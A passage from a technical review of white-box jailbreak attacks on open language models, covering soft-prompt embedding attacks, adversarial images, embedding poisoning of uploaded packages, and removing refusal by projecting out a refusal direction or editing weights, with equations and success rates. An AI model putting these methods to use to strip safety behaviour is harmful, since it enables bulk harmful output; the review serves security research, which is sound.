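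Tan and colleagues then built an attack for this situation. The attacker fine-tunes the public parent on tasks of his own and notes which jailbreak prompts still work afterwards. The parent's hidden states predict this fairly well. In Llama-2-7B, a simple linear classifier was right about 75% of the time from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. The attacker can therefore search for text whose hidden states suggest it is likely to keep working after fine-tuning. He reads hidden states during the search, but he sends the target only ordinary text.

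This attack averaged 76% across the eight families without querying the target. It beat GCG, which had full access to the target, in all eight, though by only two points in the closest case. AutoDAN, also with full access, did better than the new attack in four families and worse in the other four.

A comparison with transferred AutoDAN comes closest to isolating the value of internal information. Both attacks evolve a population of prompts on the parent model, but AutoDAN selects them by the probability of a compliant opening. It averaged 37%, about half the other attack's average. Some of the difference may come from what the attacker learns by training his own versions of the parent, which AutoDAN does not use. Still, hidden states seem to have made the search much more effective. The attacker read them in a model he had downloaded and sent the private model only a prompt.

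## Attacks on the input embeddings

GCG needs most of its computation because its suffix has to consist of tokens. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can drop that requirement. They convert the request to embeddings as usual, append vectors that need not match any token, and pass the whole sequence to the first layer. Researchers call the appended vectors a soft prompt.

An attacker can't type a soft prompt into a text box, so he has to insert its vectors directly into the running model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that every model has its own embedding space, so vectors made for one model don't carry over directly to another. They thought the attack mattered anyway, because someone who wants to produce harmful text in bulk can do it with an open model, without using a hosted one.

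### Ordinary gradient descent

Let $E$ be the embeddings of the request, $A$ the attacker's vectors, and $y^\star$ the target opening of $H$ tokens. The attacker minimises the same loss as in GCG, with vectors in place of the suffix:

$$\mathcal L(A) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p_\theta\big(y^\star_t \mid E\,\Vert\,A,\; y^\star_{<t}\big),$$

where $\Vert$ joins the two grids. Schwinn and colleagues lower this loss with signed gradient descent,

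$$A_{k+1} = A_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_A \mathcal L(A_k)\big).$$

Every number in $A$ moves by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever the gradient favours. If $g_j$ are the entries of the gradient, the loss changes by

$$\mathcal L(A_{k+1}) - \mathcal L(A_k) \approx -\alpha\sum_j |g_j|,$$

and the error of this estimate shrinks faster than $\alpha$ does. Unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step therefore always lowers the loss. GCG has no such guarantee, because a token swap is always a jump, while an attacker who works on vectors can keep to short moves. He can also move all his vectors at once, and he has no shortlist of candidates to test.

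Attacking the embeddings can take far fewer runs of the model than GCG. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the target opening for every request in Zou and colleagues' dataset after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, while GCG's original setup allowed about 256,000 runs. The 8.8 figure covers only the opening, and some of the answers then repeated one phrase over and over.

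An attacker can fit his vectors to one request or to many. An individual attack finds a separate $A_i$ for each request $i$, and a universal attack finds a single $A$ for all $N$ of them:

$$\min_{A_i}\ \mathcal L_i(A_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{A}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L_i(A).$$

An attacker has to run a new search for every request with an individual attack, but can reuse a universal attack on requests that weren't used in the search, as Zou and colleagues did with their shared suffix.

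### What counts as a success

In the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of attack on four open models with 520 harmful requests. They appended one, five or 20 vectors and checked the model's answer at 20 points during each search. Individual attacks with 20 vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded for every request at one or more of these checks. The success rate was 68.5% when they counted only the answer from the moment the target opening first appeared.

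On the other three models, the two figures were within five points of each other, and nearly all were above 93%. Those models are weaker tests, though, because GCG had already reached 99% on a version of Vicuna, the Mistral model was a base version with no refusal training, and LlamaGuard is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.

Both Llama 2 figures come from keyword matching, which counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. By that rule, gibberish counts as a success and a harmful answer that includes an apology counts as a failure. The gap between 68.5% and 100% suggests that many answers began by complying and then reverted to a refusal, which later vectors prevented. A separate toxicity classifier rated the attacked answers as more toxic than ordinary ones for three of the models, though not for Vicuna, so the keyword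 scores did reflect a real effect.

According to the preprint's appendix, the model generated the scored text after the request, the attack vectors and the target opening. Read literally, this means the experimenters supplied the compliant opening and the model only had to continue it. Some of the attack's success would then be due to answer prefilling.

Counting the best of 20 checks also raises the figures, though by less than 20 independent tries would, because the checks all come from one search. The measure is fair for an attacker with his own copy of the model, who can read 20 answers and keep the best. It is misleading when the attack is compared with one that gets only one answer.

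Another experiment in the same preprint gives some idea of how much repeated sampling alone can achieve. It used a version of Llama 2 that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. This model correctly answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books, compared with 34.5% for the original. The best embedding attack produced at least one correct answer for 30.9% of the questions, while randomly sampling 100 answers per question without an attack did so for 27.8%.

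The final version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, published at NeurIPS 2024, replaces the keyword list with a trained judge from the HarmBench benchmark but keeps the 20 checks. The individual attack again reached 100% on every model, including Llama-3-70B and two smaller models trained specifically to withstand attacks. Schwinn and colleagues also ran GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and LAA, but only LAA came close on the undefended models. They could not try LAA on the two defended models because it needs a hand-made template for each target, and none existed for those two.

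The paper describes the 20 checks only for its own attack, which may have biased the comparison. Even if the comparison was fair, it does not show that embedding access makes attacks succeed on more requests against undefended models, since a text attack did about as well. Embedding access did clearly make the attack orders of magnitude faster.

### More vectors and worse generalisation

Universal attacks usually worked on new requests. In the final version, vectors fitted to half of the HarmBench requests succeeded on 91.6% of the other half for Llama 2 and on 96% to 98% for the two defended models.

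Using more embedding vectors could make a universal attack less effective. In the preprint, the search for a universal attack on Llama 2 used a quarter of the requests. At the end of the search, the attack succeeded on 89.7% of the remaining requests with one vector and on 66.9% with 20. Twenty vectors have 20 times as many numbers to adjust, and the search apparently overfit the requests it used. Schwinn and colleagues also found that vectors from the last step of a search did worse than those from earlier steps, which is the same overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw when they ran GCG for too long.

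Replacing the optimized vectors with their nearest tokens does not produce a working text attack, but an attacker can use a compromised model to write one. Schwinn and colleagues applied a universal attack to Llama 2 and then prompted it to write 200 jailbreak prompts for each new request. These prompts reached a success rate of 43.6%, whereas an unattacked Llama 2 generally refused to write any. The attacker needs control over the embeddings only while searching for prompts, and can then deliver them as text.

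### The comparison with fine-tuning

Schwinn and colleagues found that a universal attack on Llama 2's input embeddings succeeded slightly more often than fine-tuning its weights, whereas the depth claim in its simplest form predicts that changing the weights should work better. Fine-tuning for 50 steps on 100 transcripts of harmful conversations gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.8%. In the preprint, the embedding attack matched that rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90. In the final version, it matched the rate after nine steps and reached 91.6% after 20. The embedding attack also used less memory and required no examples of harmful answers beyond the target openings.

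This is weak evidence for ranking the two levels. The fine-tuning was one short run on one dataset, and nobody tuned it to be as strong as possible. The 88.8% figure is the same in both versions of the paper, although the final version describes a different set of requests and a different judge, so the comparison may mix old and new measurements. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that searched for the best settings for every attack, found the embedding attack comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

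### The same attack under stricter judges

Other researchers have since rerun Schwinn and colleagues' attack and scored the complete answers. The largest correction comes from Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*. They counted an answer as harmful only when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it so. Alongside it they ran GCG, and an attack of their own that appends nothing and shifts the embeddings $E$ of the request itself. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided doing that, for fear of spoiling the answers. Li, Fung and colleagues keep the shifted embeddings $E'$ close to the originals by adding a penalty to the loss,

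$$\mathcal L(E') + \lambda\,\lVert E'-E\rVert^2 .$$

The shifts were so small that each vector's nearest token was still the original one. The table gives success rates on AdvBench's 520 requests, rounded to whole percentages.

| Target | GCG suffix, two judges | Appended vectors, keywords | Appended vectors, two judges | Request's own vectors, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 29% | 70% | 46% | 79% |
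| Llama-2-7B | 38% | 41% | 49% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 19% | 18% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 83% | 18% | 76% |

On Llama-3.2-3B, the attack using appended vectors had a success rate of 83% when scored by keyword matching but 18% when scored by the judges. On Llama 2, keyword matching was too strict instead, so no simple correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

GCG and the appended-vector attack both use gradients from the same model and add something after the request without changing the request itself. GCG can add only tokens, while the other attack can add any vectors. The vectors did better than GCG on three models and slightly worse on Llama-3.2-3B, and the pattern was the same on a second set of requests from HarmBench. Being able to use any vectors seems to help, but by a much smaller margin than in the original papers.

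The last column has by far the highest numbers but is harder to interpret. Its attack gets up to four passes per request, each aiming at a different target opening, and the other attacks did not get these retries. After a single pass, with success judged by keywords, it trailed the appended vectors on three of the four models, so the retries may explain much of its lead. Its success also fell by 26 to 35 points when Li, Fung and colleagues moved from AdvBench to HarmBench, so the choice of requests mattered about as much as many differences between attacks.

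In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop with other judges. They ran Schwinn and colleagues' attack until the model produced the target opening, then scored the full answer. Success on Llama 2 fell from nearly 100% to 74%, and the average over six models was 57%. DRA, a black-box text attack that disguises the harmful words and has the model reassemble them, averaged 87% on the same models.

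### Images as a test of continuity

Embedding attacks give the attacker deeper access to the model than text attacks do, and they also make the input continuous. To find out which difference matters, it would help to test a continuous input that an ordinary user can supply.

In many multimodal models, uploading an image lets a user indirectly choose some of the language model's input vectors. A network called a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projection maps those into the language model's embedding space. The language model then processes them alongside the text embeddings. Pixel values are fine-grained enough for gradient descent to treat them as continuous, so if embedding attacks work because embeddings are continuous, attacks through images should work too.

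Carlini, Nasr and colleagues compared text and image attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), shortly before GCG appeared. They tried to make models output a toxic phrase, which is easier than getting a full answer to a harmful request. The better of two text attacks, ARCA, could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded against Vicuna at most 8% of the time. Images optimised by gradient descent succeeded 100% of the time on all the multimodal models they tried. One of these, Mini GPT-4, passes its image vectors to a copy of Vicuna with unchanged weights, so the text and image attacks targeted much the same language model.

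Carlini and colleagues tested whether the text attacks failed because no suitable text existed or because they couldn't find it. They built a set of problems on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, for which brute force had already found a solution, so any failure meant that the attack had missed text that existed. ARCA solved 11% of the problems and the other attack, GBDA, solved 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 31% and 10%.

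Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would also break safety-trained models, and GCG did so within the year. The image results are therefore good evidence that continuity makes an attack easier to find, but they don't show that text can't achieve the same thing. The comparison between images and text is also imperfect, because an image gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do.

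Some newer models, such as Meta's Chameleon, remove this continuity by converting images into tokens from a fixed list, as they do with text. The conversion has no useful gradient, which blocks a straightforward attack. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, replaced it with a continuous approximation while searching for attack images, so that gradient descent worked again. The resulting images drew out harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. They beat text attacks optimised for the same objective and used a third of the computation. This fits well with the explanation that continuity makes image inputs easier to attack, although the images covered 50 times as many input tokens as the text attacks, which may account for part of the advantage.

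### Image attacks on current models

A remote user can send an adversarial image to a hosted model but can't compute the model's gradients, so they have to make the image on an open model and hope it transfers. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large and mostly unsuccessful effort to do this with universal images. Partial transfer occurred only between models that started from identical weights and differed in some of their later training. The paper suggests that an image may have so many degrees of freedom that it fits the source model too closely.

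*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports that diagnosis. It restricts the image during the search by transforming it and penalising irregular patterns, and it optimises for the answer's meaning rather than an exact opening. The resulting images transferred well between models and to requests not used in the search. As with the universal soft prompts, constraining the attack helped it generalise.

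*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a study of adversarial images in general and not only of jailbreaks, found that current multimodal models are still vulnerable to images optimised against the vision encoder alone. The attacker does not need to compute gradients through the language model. If a product uses a publicly available encoder, the attacker might not need the rest of its weights.

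Image attacks therefore work reliably for attackers who have the model's weights and less predictably for everyone else. An attacker can deliver the image by simply uploading a file, and the main constraint is now the access needed to search for an image that works.

### Embedding poisoning

In a soft prompt attack, the attacker runs the model. Yuan and colleagues instead consider an attacker who tampers with a model that someone else will run. Their method alters the embedding layer's output before it reaches the rest of the model, without changing the prompt or the weights.

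The change is very simple. For a token $i$ that carries the harmful meaning of the request, the attack adds an amount $\beta$ to a single coordinate $k$ of its embedding:

$$\hat e_i = e_i + \beta\,u_k,$$

where $u_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues increased $\beta$ gradually on Llama 2 and read the answers. At small values the model still refused. At large ones it lost track of the request and wrote about something else, or produced gibberish. In between lay a range where some answers were fully harmful, as if the model still understood the request but no longer recognised it as one to refuse. They found this range for every coordinate they sampled. The attack searches for it by trial and error and, like Dubey and colleagues' random noise, needs no gradients.

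The attack's success rate averaged 96.4% across six open models. It took about 42 tries per request on average, and 167 on Gemma-7B, the most resistant model. Chance helped many of those tries. When Yuan and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable token, the average success rate fell to 77.7%, and the rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99% to 62%. The same classifier scored the results and determined when the search stopped, so any harmless answer it misclassified as harmful counted as a success. In addition, one of the six targets was a Mistral-7B model, and the Mistral-7B model that Dubey and colleagues tested answered nearly every harmful request without any attack.

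The attacker must prepare the altered vectors in advance, package them with the model and code that inserts them, and upload the package to a public platform as if it were an ordinary release. The code runs on the downloader's machine. When a user's request matches an entry in the stored list, the code shifts the embedding and the model complies. Scans of the weights or the prompt find nothing, but comparing the files with the original release would expose the change.

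The attacker needs no prior access to the victim's machine, but the victim must run the attacker's code. The attack doesn't work on hosted models unless the company hosting them loads the tampered files. Anyone who can get a modified package accepted could also ship modified weights, which would work without a list of requests prepared in advance. The main advantage of poisoning the embeddings is that a check of the weights would miss it.

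## Attacks on hidden states

Hidden states are the vectors that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Most embedding attacks search for their vectors by gradient descent or trial and error, but an attacker who targets hidden states can often skip that search, because a vector computed from simple averages works on nearly every request.

### Reading a direction from two sets of prompts

The attacker runs the model on a set of harmful requests $\mathcal H$ and a set of harmless ones $\mathcal B$. Each time, he records the hidden state $h(x)$ at the same layer and position. The difference of means is

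$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal B} h(x).$$

Averaging cancels most of the variation among requests within each set and keeps the difference between the sets. If the model refuses one set and answers the other, $r$ should contain whatever leads to refusal. It will also contain anything else that differs between the sets, such as length or subject matter.

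*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by using matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, where one letter stands for refusing and the other for complying. The method averages the differences in hidden states at that letter, then adds a multiple of this average to the hidden states at every position after the user's prompt.

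Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and that harmful requests average $(4,5)$ and harmless ones $(1,1)$. Then $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and its unit vector is $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The component of a hidden state along this direction is $\hat r\cdot h$, which is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one. Adding $r$ to a harmless request at $(1,2)$ moves it to $(4,6)$ and raises its component from 2.2 to 7.2, well into the range of requests that the model refuses.

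To prevent a refusal, the attacker can subtract $r$, or he can project the direction out:

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

| Harmful request | Before | After subtracting $r$ | After projecting out $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(5,5)$, component 7.0 | $(2,1)$, component 2.0 | $(0.8,-0.6)$, component 0 |
| B | $(2,4)$, component 4.4 | $(-1,0)$, component −0.6 | $(-0.64,0.48)$, component 0 |

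Subtraction moves every hidden state by the same amount, so the result depends on where the state started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this criticism of contrastive activation addition, which does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. Projection instead sets every request's component along $\hat r$ to 0 and leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged. Because the harmless average was 1.4, projection also shifts harmless requests a little.

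Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 on 50 multiple-choice questions. Adding the steering vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. With a system prompt that told the model to refuse, the probability was 0.95, and subtracting the vector lowered it only to 0.82. Larger multiples of the vector made the model's written answers worse. The method may also work less well on refusals in ordinary conversation, since a 2024 paper that Panickssery co-wrote describes it as effective for refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in long answers.

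### Removing refusal from 13 models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known work on the subject. The researchers applied the difference of means to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They read the hidden states at the template tokens between the user's request and the model's answer.

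Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most, among those that caused refusals when added and barely affected responses to harmless requests when removed. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing the words that open a refusal. Among the remaining layers, the best direction usually came from near the middle of the stack. This doesn't fit well with the idea that later layers are always the better target.

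Arditi and colleagues then projected the chosen direction out at every layer and position and gave each model 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before the change, but mostly complied after it. The answers were scored with a safety classifier as well as a list of refusal phrases, so the result does not depend on keyword matching alone.

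Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker can make the same change permanently in the weights. Each attention or feed-forward block adds a vector $Wt$ to the running total $x$, where $W$ is the block's output matrix and $t$ is what the block has computed. If earlier projections have already removed the component of $x$ along $\hat r$, then projecting again after the addition gives

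$$(x+Wt)-\hat r\hat r^{\top}(x+Wt) = x+(W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W)\,t.$$

Replacing $W$ with $W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W$ has the same effect as projecting the direction $\hat r$ out of the hidden state. The attacker does this for the embedding table and every other matrix that writes to the residual stream, so the model never represents that direction. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. The method needs neither gradients nor examples of harmful answers.

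This equivalence poses a problem for the depth claim. Projection attacks hidden states and the edit attacks weights, but both produce the same model behaviour and so succeed equally often.

The edit only slightly reduces the model's general ability. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than one percentage point on average. The largest drop on these tests was Qwen-7B's, from 48.1% to 41.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All 13 models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a model's tendency to refuse may have helped it avoid false answers.

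### How the edit compares with text attacks

Arditi and colleagues also tested the weight edit on 159 requests from HarmBench and compared the results with those for text attacks. HarmBench's rules keep each model's default system prompt in place. The table gives success rates under those rules, except in the column for the edit without a system prompt.

| Target | No attack | PAIR | GCG, one suffix per request | GCG, shared suffix | Weight edit | Weight edit, no system prompt |
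|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 34.5% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.5% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 36.0% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 7.0% | 58.0% | 79.5% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 9.5% | 51.5% | 83.5% | 75.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 8.5% | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | 78.0% | 79.2% |

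With the system prompt in place, GCG with a separate suffix for each request did much better than the weight edit on all three Llama 2 models and about as well on two Qwen models. GCG with one suffix shared across all requests is a fairer comparison, because the edit is also a single change that has to work on every request. The edit beat the shared suffix by six to nine points on Qwen and by less than three on Llama-2-7B, but did slightly worse on the two larger Llama 2 models. On this evidence, an attack that changes matrices throughout the model has no consistent advantage over a text attack.

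With Llama 2's default system prompt, a short text that tells the model to be safe and avoid harmful content, the edited Llama-2-7B complied with 22.6% of the requests. Without it, the model complied with 79.9%. The wording alone doesn't explain this difference, because when Arditi and colleagues gave the same prompt to two edited Qwen models, compliance fell by only four to six points. They also tested the edited Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B under 12 system-prompt conditions each. Compliance averaged 30.0% for Llama-2-7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen-7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts unusually closely, and the edit did not remove that tendency.

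The higher figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who holds the weights, since he can delete the system prompt. They don't show that the edit beats GCG, because all the GCG figures come from runs with the system prompt in place, and deleting it might have helped GCG too. Part of the apparent benefit of access to the model's internals comes from controlling all of its text.

### A trained classifier in place of the average

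A difference of means gives full weight to every difference between the two averages. For example, if one coordinate encodes request length and the harmful requests happen to be somewhat longer on average, that coordinate contributes to $r$ even if length varies so much within each set that it predicts harmfulness poorly. A trained classifier would give that coordinate little weight.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, built their SCAV attack on such a classifier. They call it an "embedding-level" attack, but it changes hidden states. For each layer, they train a linear classifier to estimate the probability that a hidden state comes from a harmful request:

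$$P(h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h+b).$$

In Vicuna and Llama 2, these classifiers were more than 95% accurate from about the tenth layer onwards. They were much less accurate in Alpaca, which had no safety training.

The attack looks for the smallest shift that brings $P(h)$ down to a low threshold $P_0$. The shortest route runs straight towards the classifier's boundary, so the shift points along $w$, and its signed length is

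$$\varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(P_0)-b-w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(P_0)=\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose $w=(1.2,1.6)$, which has length 2, and $b=-8$. Suppose also that the threshold is a probability of 1%, whose logit is −4.6. Request A, at $(5,5)$, scores $w\cdot h+b=6$, which the classifier converts to a 99.8% probability of being harmful. The attack needs a shift of $(-4.6-6)/2=-5.3$. Request B, at $(2,4)$, scores 0.8, a probability of 69%, and needs a shift of only −2.7. The attacker no longer has to guess one strength for all requests, and small shifts are less likely to produce gibberish.

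SCAV skips any layer whose classifier is inaccurate, and it recalculates the shift at each later layer after the earlier changes have taken effect. Changing several layers matters because the model can partly undo a single change. When Xu, Huang and colleagues shifted one layer of Llama-2-7B, the estimated probability of harm fell at that layer but rose again over the following layers. Shifting four consecutive layers prevented this recovery. They also attacked single layers at four depths. The attack at the very start of the stack had no effect, while the other three increased compliance. The layer therefore has to be deep enough for its hidden state to encode that the request is harmful.

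On 50 AdvBench requests, SCAV got useful harmful answers from Llama-2-7B 92% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. The average over seven open models was 84%, or nearly 100% when measured by keyword matching. The two earlier hidden-state attacks in the comparison reached 68% and 86% on Llama-2-7B. Neither used a plain difference of means, as Arditi and colleagues did, so the results don't show how much SCAV would improve on their method.

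The same paper has one of the better tests of delivery access. Xu, Huang and colleagues also used their classifier to guide a search for text prompts, which they mutated with AutoDAN's method. These prompts got useful answers to 44% of the AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B and 28% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 92% and 96% for the hidden-state version. The attacker reads hidden states during the search in both versions, and the main difference is whether he delivers text or a shift in the hidden states. The gap supports the depth claim, although some of it may come from the difficulty of searching over text, and both targets are Llama 2 models, which resist text attacks unusually well.

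### Whether refusal is one direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals. They did not show that it is the only such direction, and they noted that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Later papers have challenged the idea of a single refusal direction in three ways, each with different consequences for an attacker.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) searches for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. The search rewards a direction if removing it makes the model answer harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. It also penalises any change that removal causes in answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions jailbroke models about as well as the difference of means and did less damage. The drop in TruthfulQA score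 was about 40% smaller on average.

They then searched for whole cones of directions. A cone here contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1+\lambda_2 b_2+\dots+\lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 \text{ and not all zero},$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. The search requires every direction in the cone to control refusal, not only the $b_i$ themselves. It found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

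Removing $b_1$ can stop refusals even when the perpendicular $b_2$ remains, because later layers compute their output from earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers, so perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. They therefore searched for directions whose removal leaves the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each of these jailbroke models more often than random directions did, though the success rate fell with each further direction. On Gemma-2-2B, removing at least four of them together worked better than removing the difference of means. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement.

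These results mean an attacker has more ways to switch off refusal. If one direction has bad side effects, the attacker can look for another, and a defence that protects only the difference-of-means direction leaves the others open. The number of separate mechanisms is less certain, because Wollschläger and colleagues searched for every direction using the same target answers, which they had produced with the original difference-of-means direction.

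### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the earlier work conflated two signals, harmfulness and refusal, that appear at different tokens. They noticed that models refuse much less often without the template tokens that normally follow a request, so they compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with that at the last token of the whole prompt.

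The useful cases are the model's mistakes. When the model answered harmful requests, their hidden states lay close to those of other harmful requests at the end of the request, but close to those of accepted requests by the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The difference of means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for GPT-OSS.

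Zhao and colleagues tested whether the directions have different effects by asking models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction does not alter the model's judgement of harm.

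That second result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a refusing word. In the comments on the forum post of the same title, a reader asked whether the refusal direction was producing real refusals or just the answer "No", and the authors replied that it may work by directly eliciting refusal tokens. In an example from their slides, the request was harmful and the normal answer was "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The direction may thus push towards "No" whatever the model's judgement. This problem does not affect the switch from "No" to "Certainly" or the comparison of hidden states at the two positions.

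If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, an attacker can prevent a refusal without making a harmful request look harmless to the model. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely intact. Defenders can use this remaining signal, and *HARC* (2026) proposes training that links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

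Ordinary text can also break the link between representing a request as harmful and refusing it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated harmful requests into 18 languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate rose from about 8% in languages with plentiful training data, such as English and Spanish, to over 70% in languages with less data, such as Swahili and Zulu. In a middle group that included Hindi and Swahili, a classifier could still detect harmfulness from the hidden states, but the states' component along the refusal direction was too small to trigger a refusal.

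Rewriting a question as multiple choice has a similar effect. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested hazardous questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form. The multiple-choice format lowered the questions' cosine similarity with the refusal direction from between 0.11 and 0.12 to under 0.04, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, and the model almost never refused. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

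### Several directions with a shared core

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of harmful requests and of requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refused requests. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

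Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until in most cases they refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as a legal warning or a short statement of confusion. Joad and colleagues then broke the hidden states down into simpler features and found a small core that all 11 categories share, along with many features specific to one or a few categories.

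Removal had much less uniform effects. On a common set of prompts that the models had originally refused, removing the direction for a single category turned 0–14% of refusals into compliance on Gemma, 14–39% on Llama-3-8B and 1–74% on Qwen-7B, depending on the category. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised these figures to 81%, 70% and 87% respectively.

The geometry may explain why adding a direction tolerates more error in that direction than removing it does. Suppose the shared core is a unit vector $c$, and an attacker uses a unit vector $d$ that has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Adding $d$ moves the hidden state half as far along $c$ as adding $c$ would, and doubling the strength makes up the difference. Projecting $d$ out of $c$ leaves $c-0.5d$, which still has a component of $1-0.5^2=0.75$ along $c$, and a projection has no strength setting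 that the attacker could increase to remove the rest.

Joad and colleagues also write that removing the general safety direction made refusals collapse on the safety categories and left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the others. This is hard to reconcile with the result on the common set, where the same direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into compliance. The collapse on safety categories agrees with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who computed and tested their direction on harmful requests.

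The choice of example requests matters because a direction computed from one narrow kind of refusal may leave other kinds in place. A broad sample can capture most of what the kinds share, and collecting one requires only requests that the model refuses. The differences between kinds of refusal therefore make refusal slightly more work to remove, but they offer little protection on a model whose weights are public.

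## Attacks on attention heads, neurons and experts

A hidden state is the running total of the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks so far, so a refusal direction must come from some of these components. If a few of them supply most of it, an attacker could change only those. Several papers report something close to this, in one case with a single neuron. But their results are hard to compare, because some researchers switched a component off and others made it work against refusal.

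### Testing whether a component matters

The basic test is ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing what changes. For a component $c$, the effect on the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\Delta(c) = \text{ASR}(\text{model with } c \text{ switched off}) - \text{ASR}(\text{unchanged model}).$$

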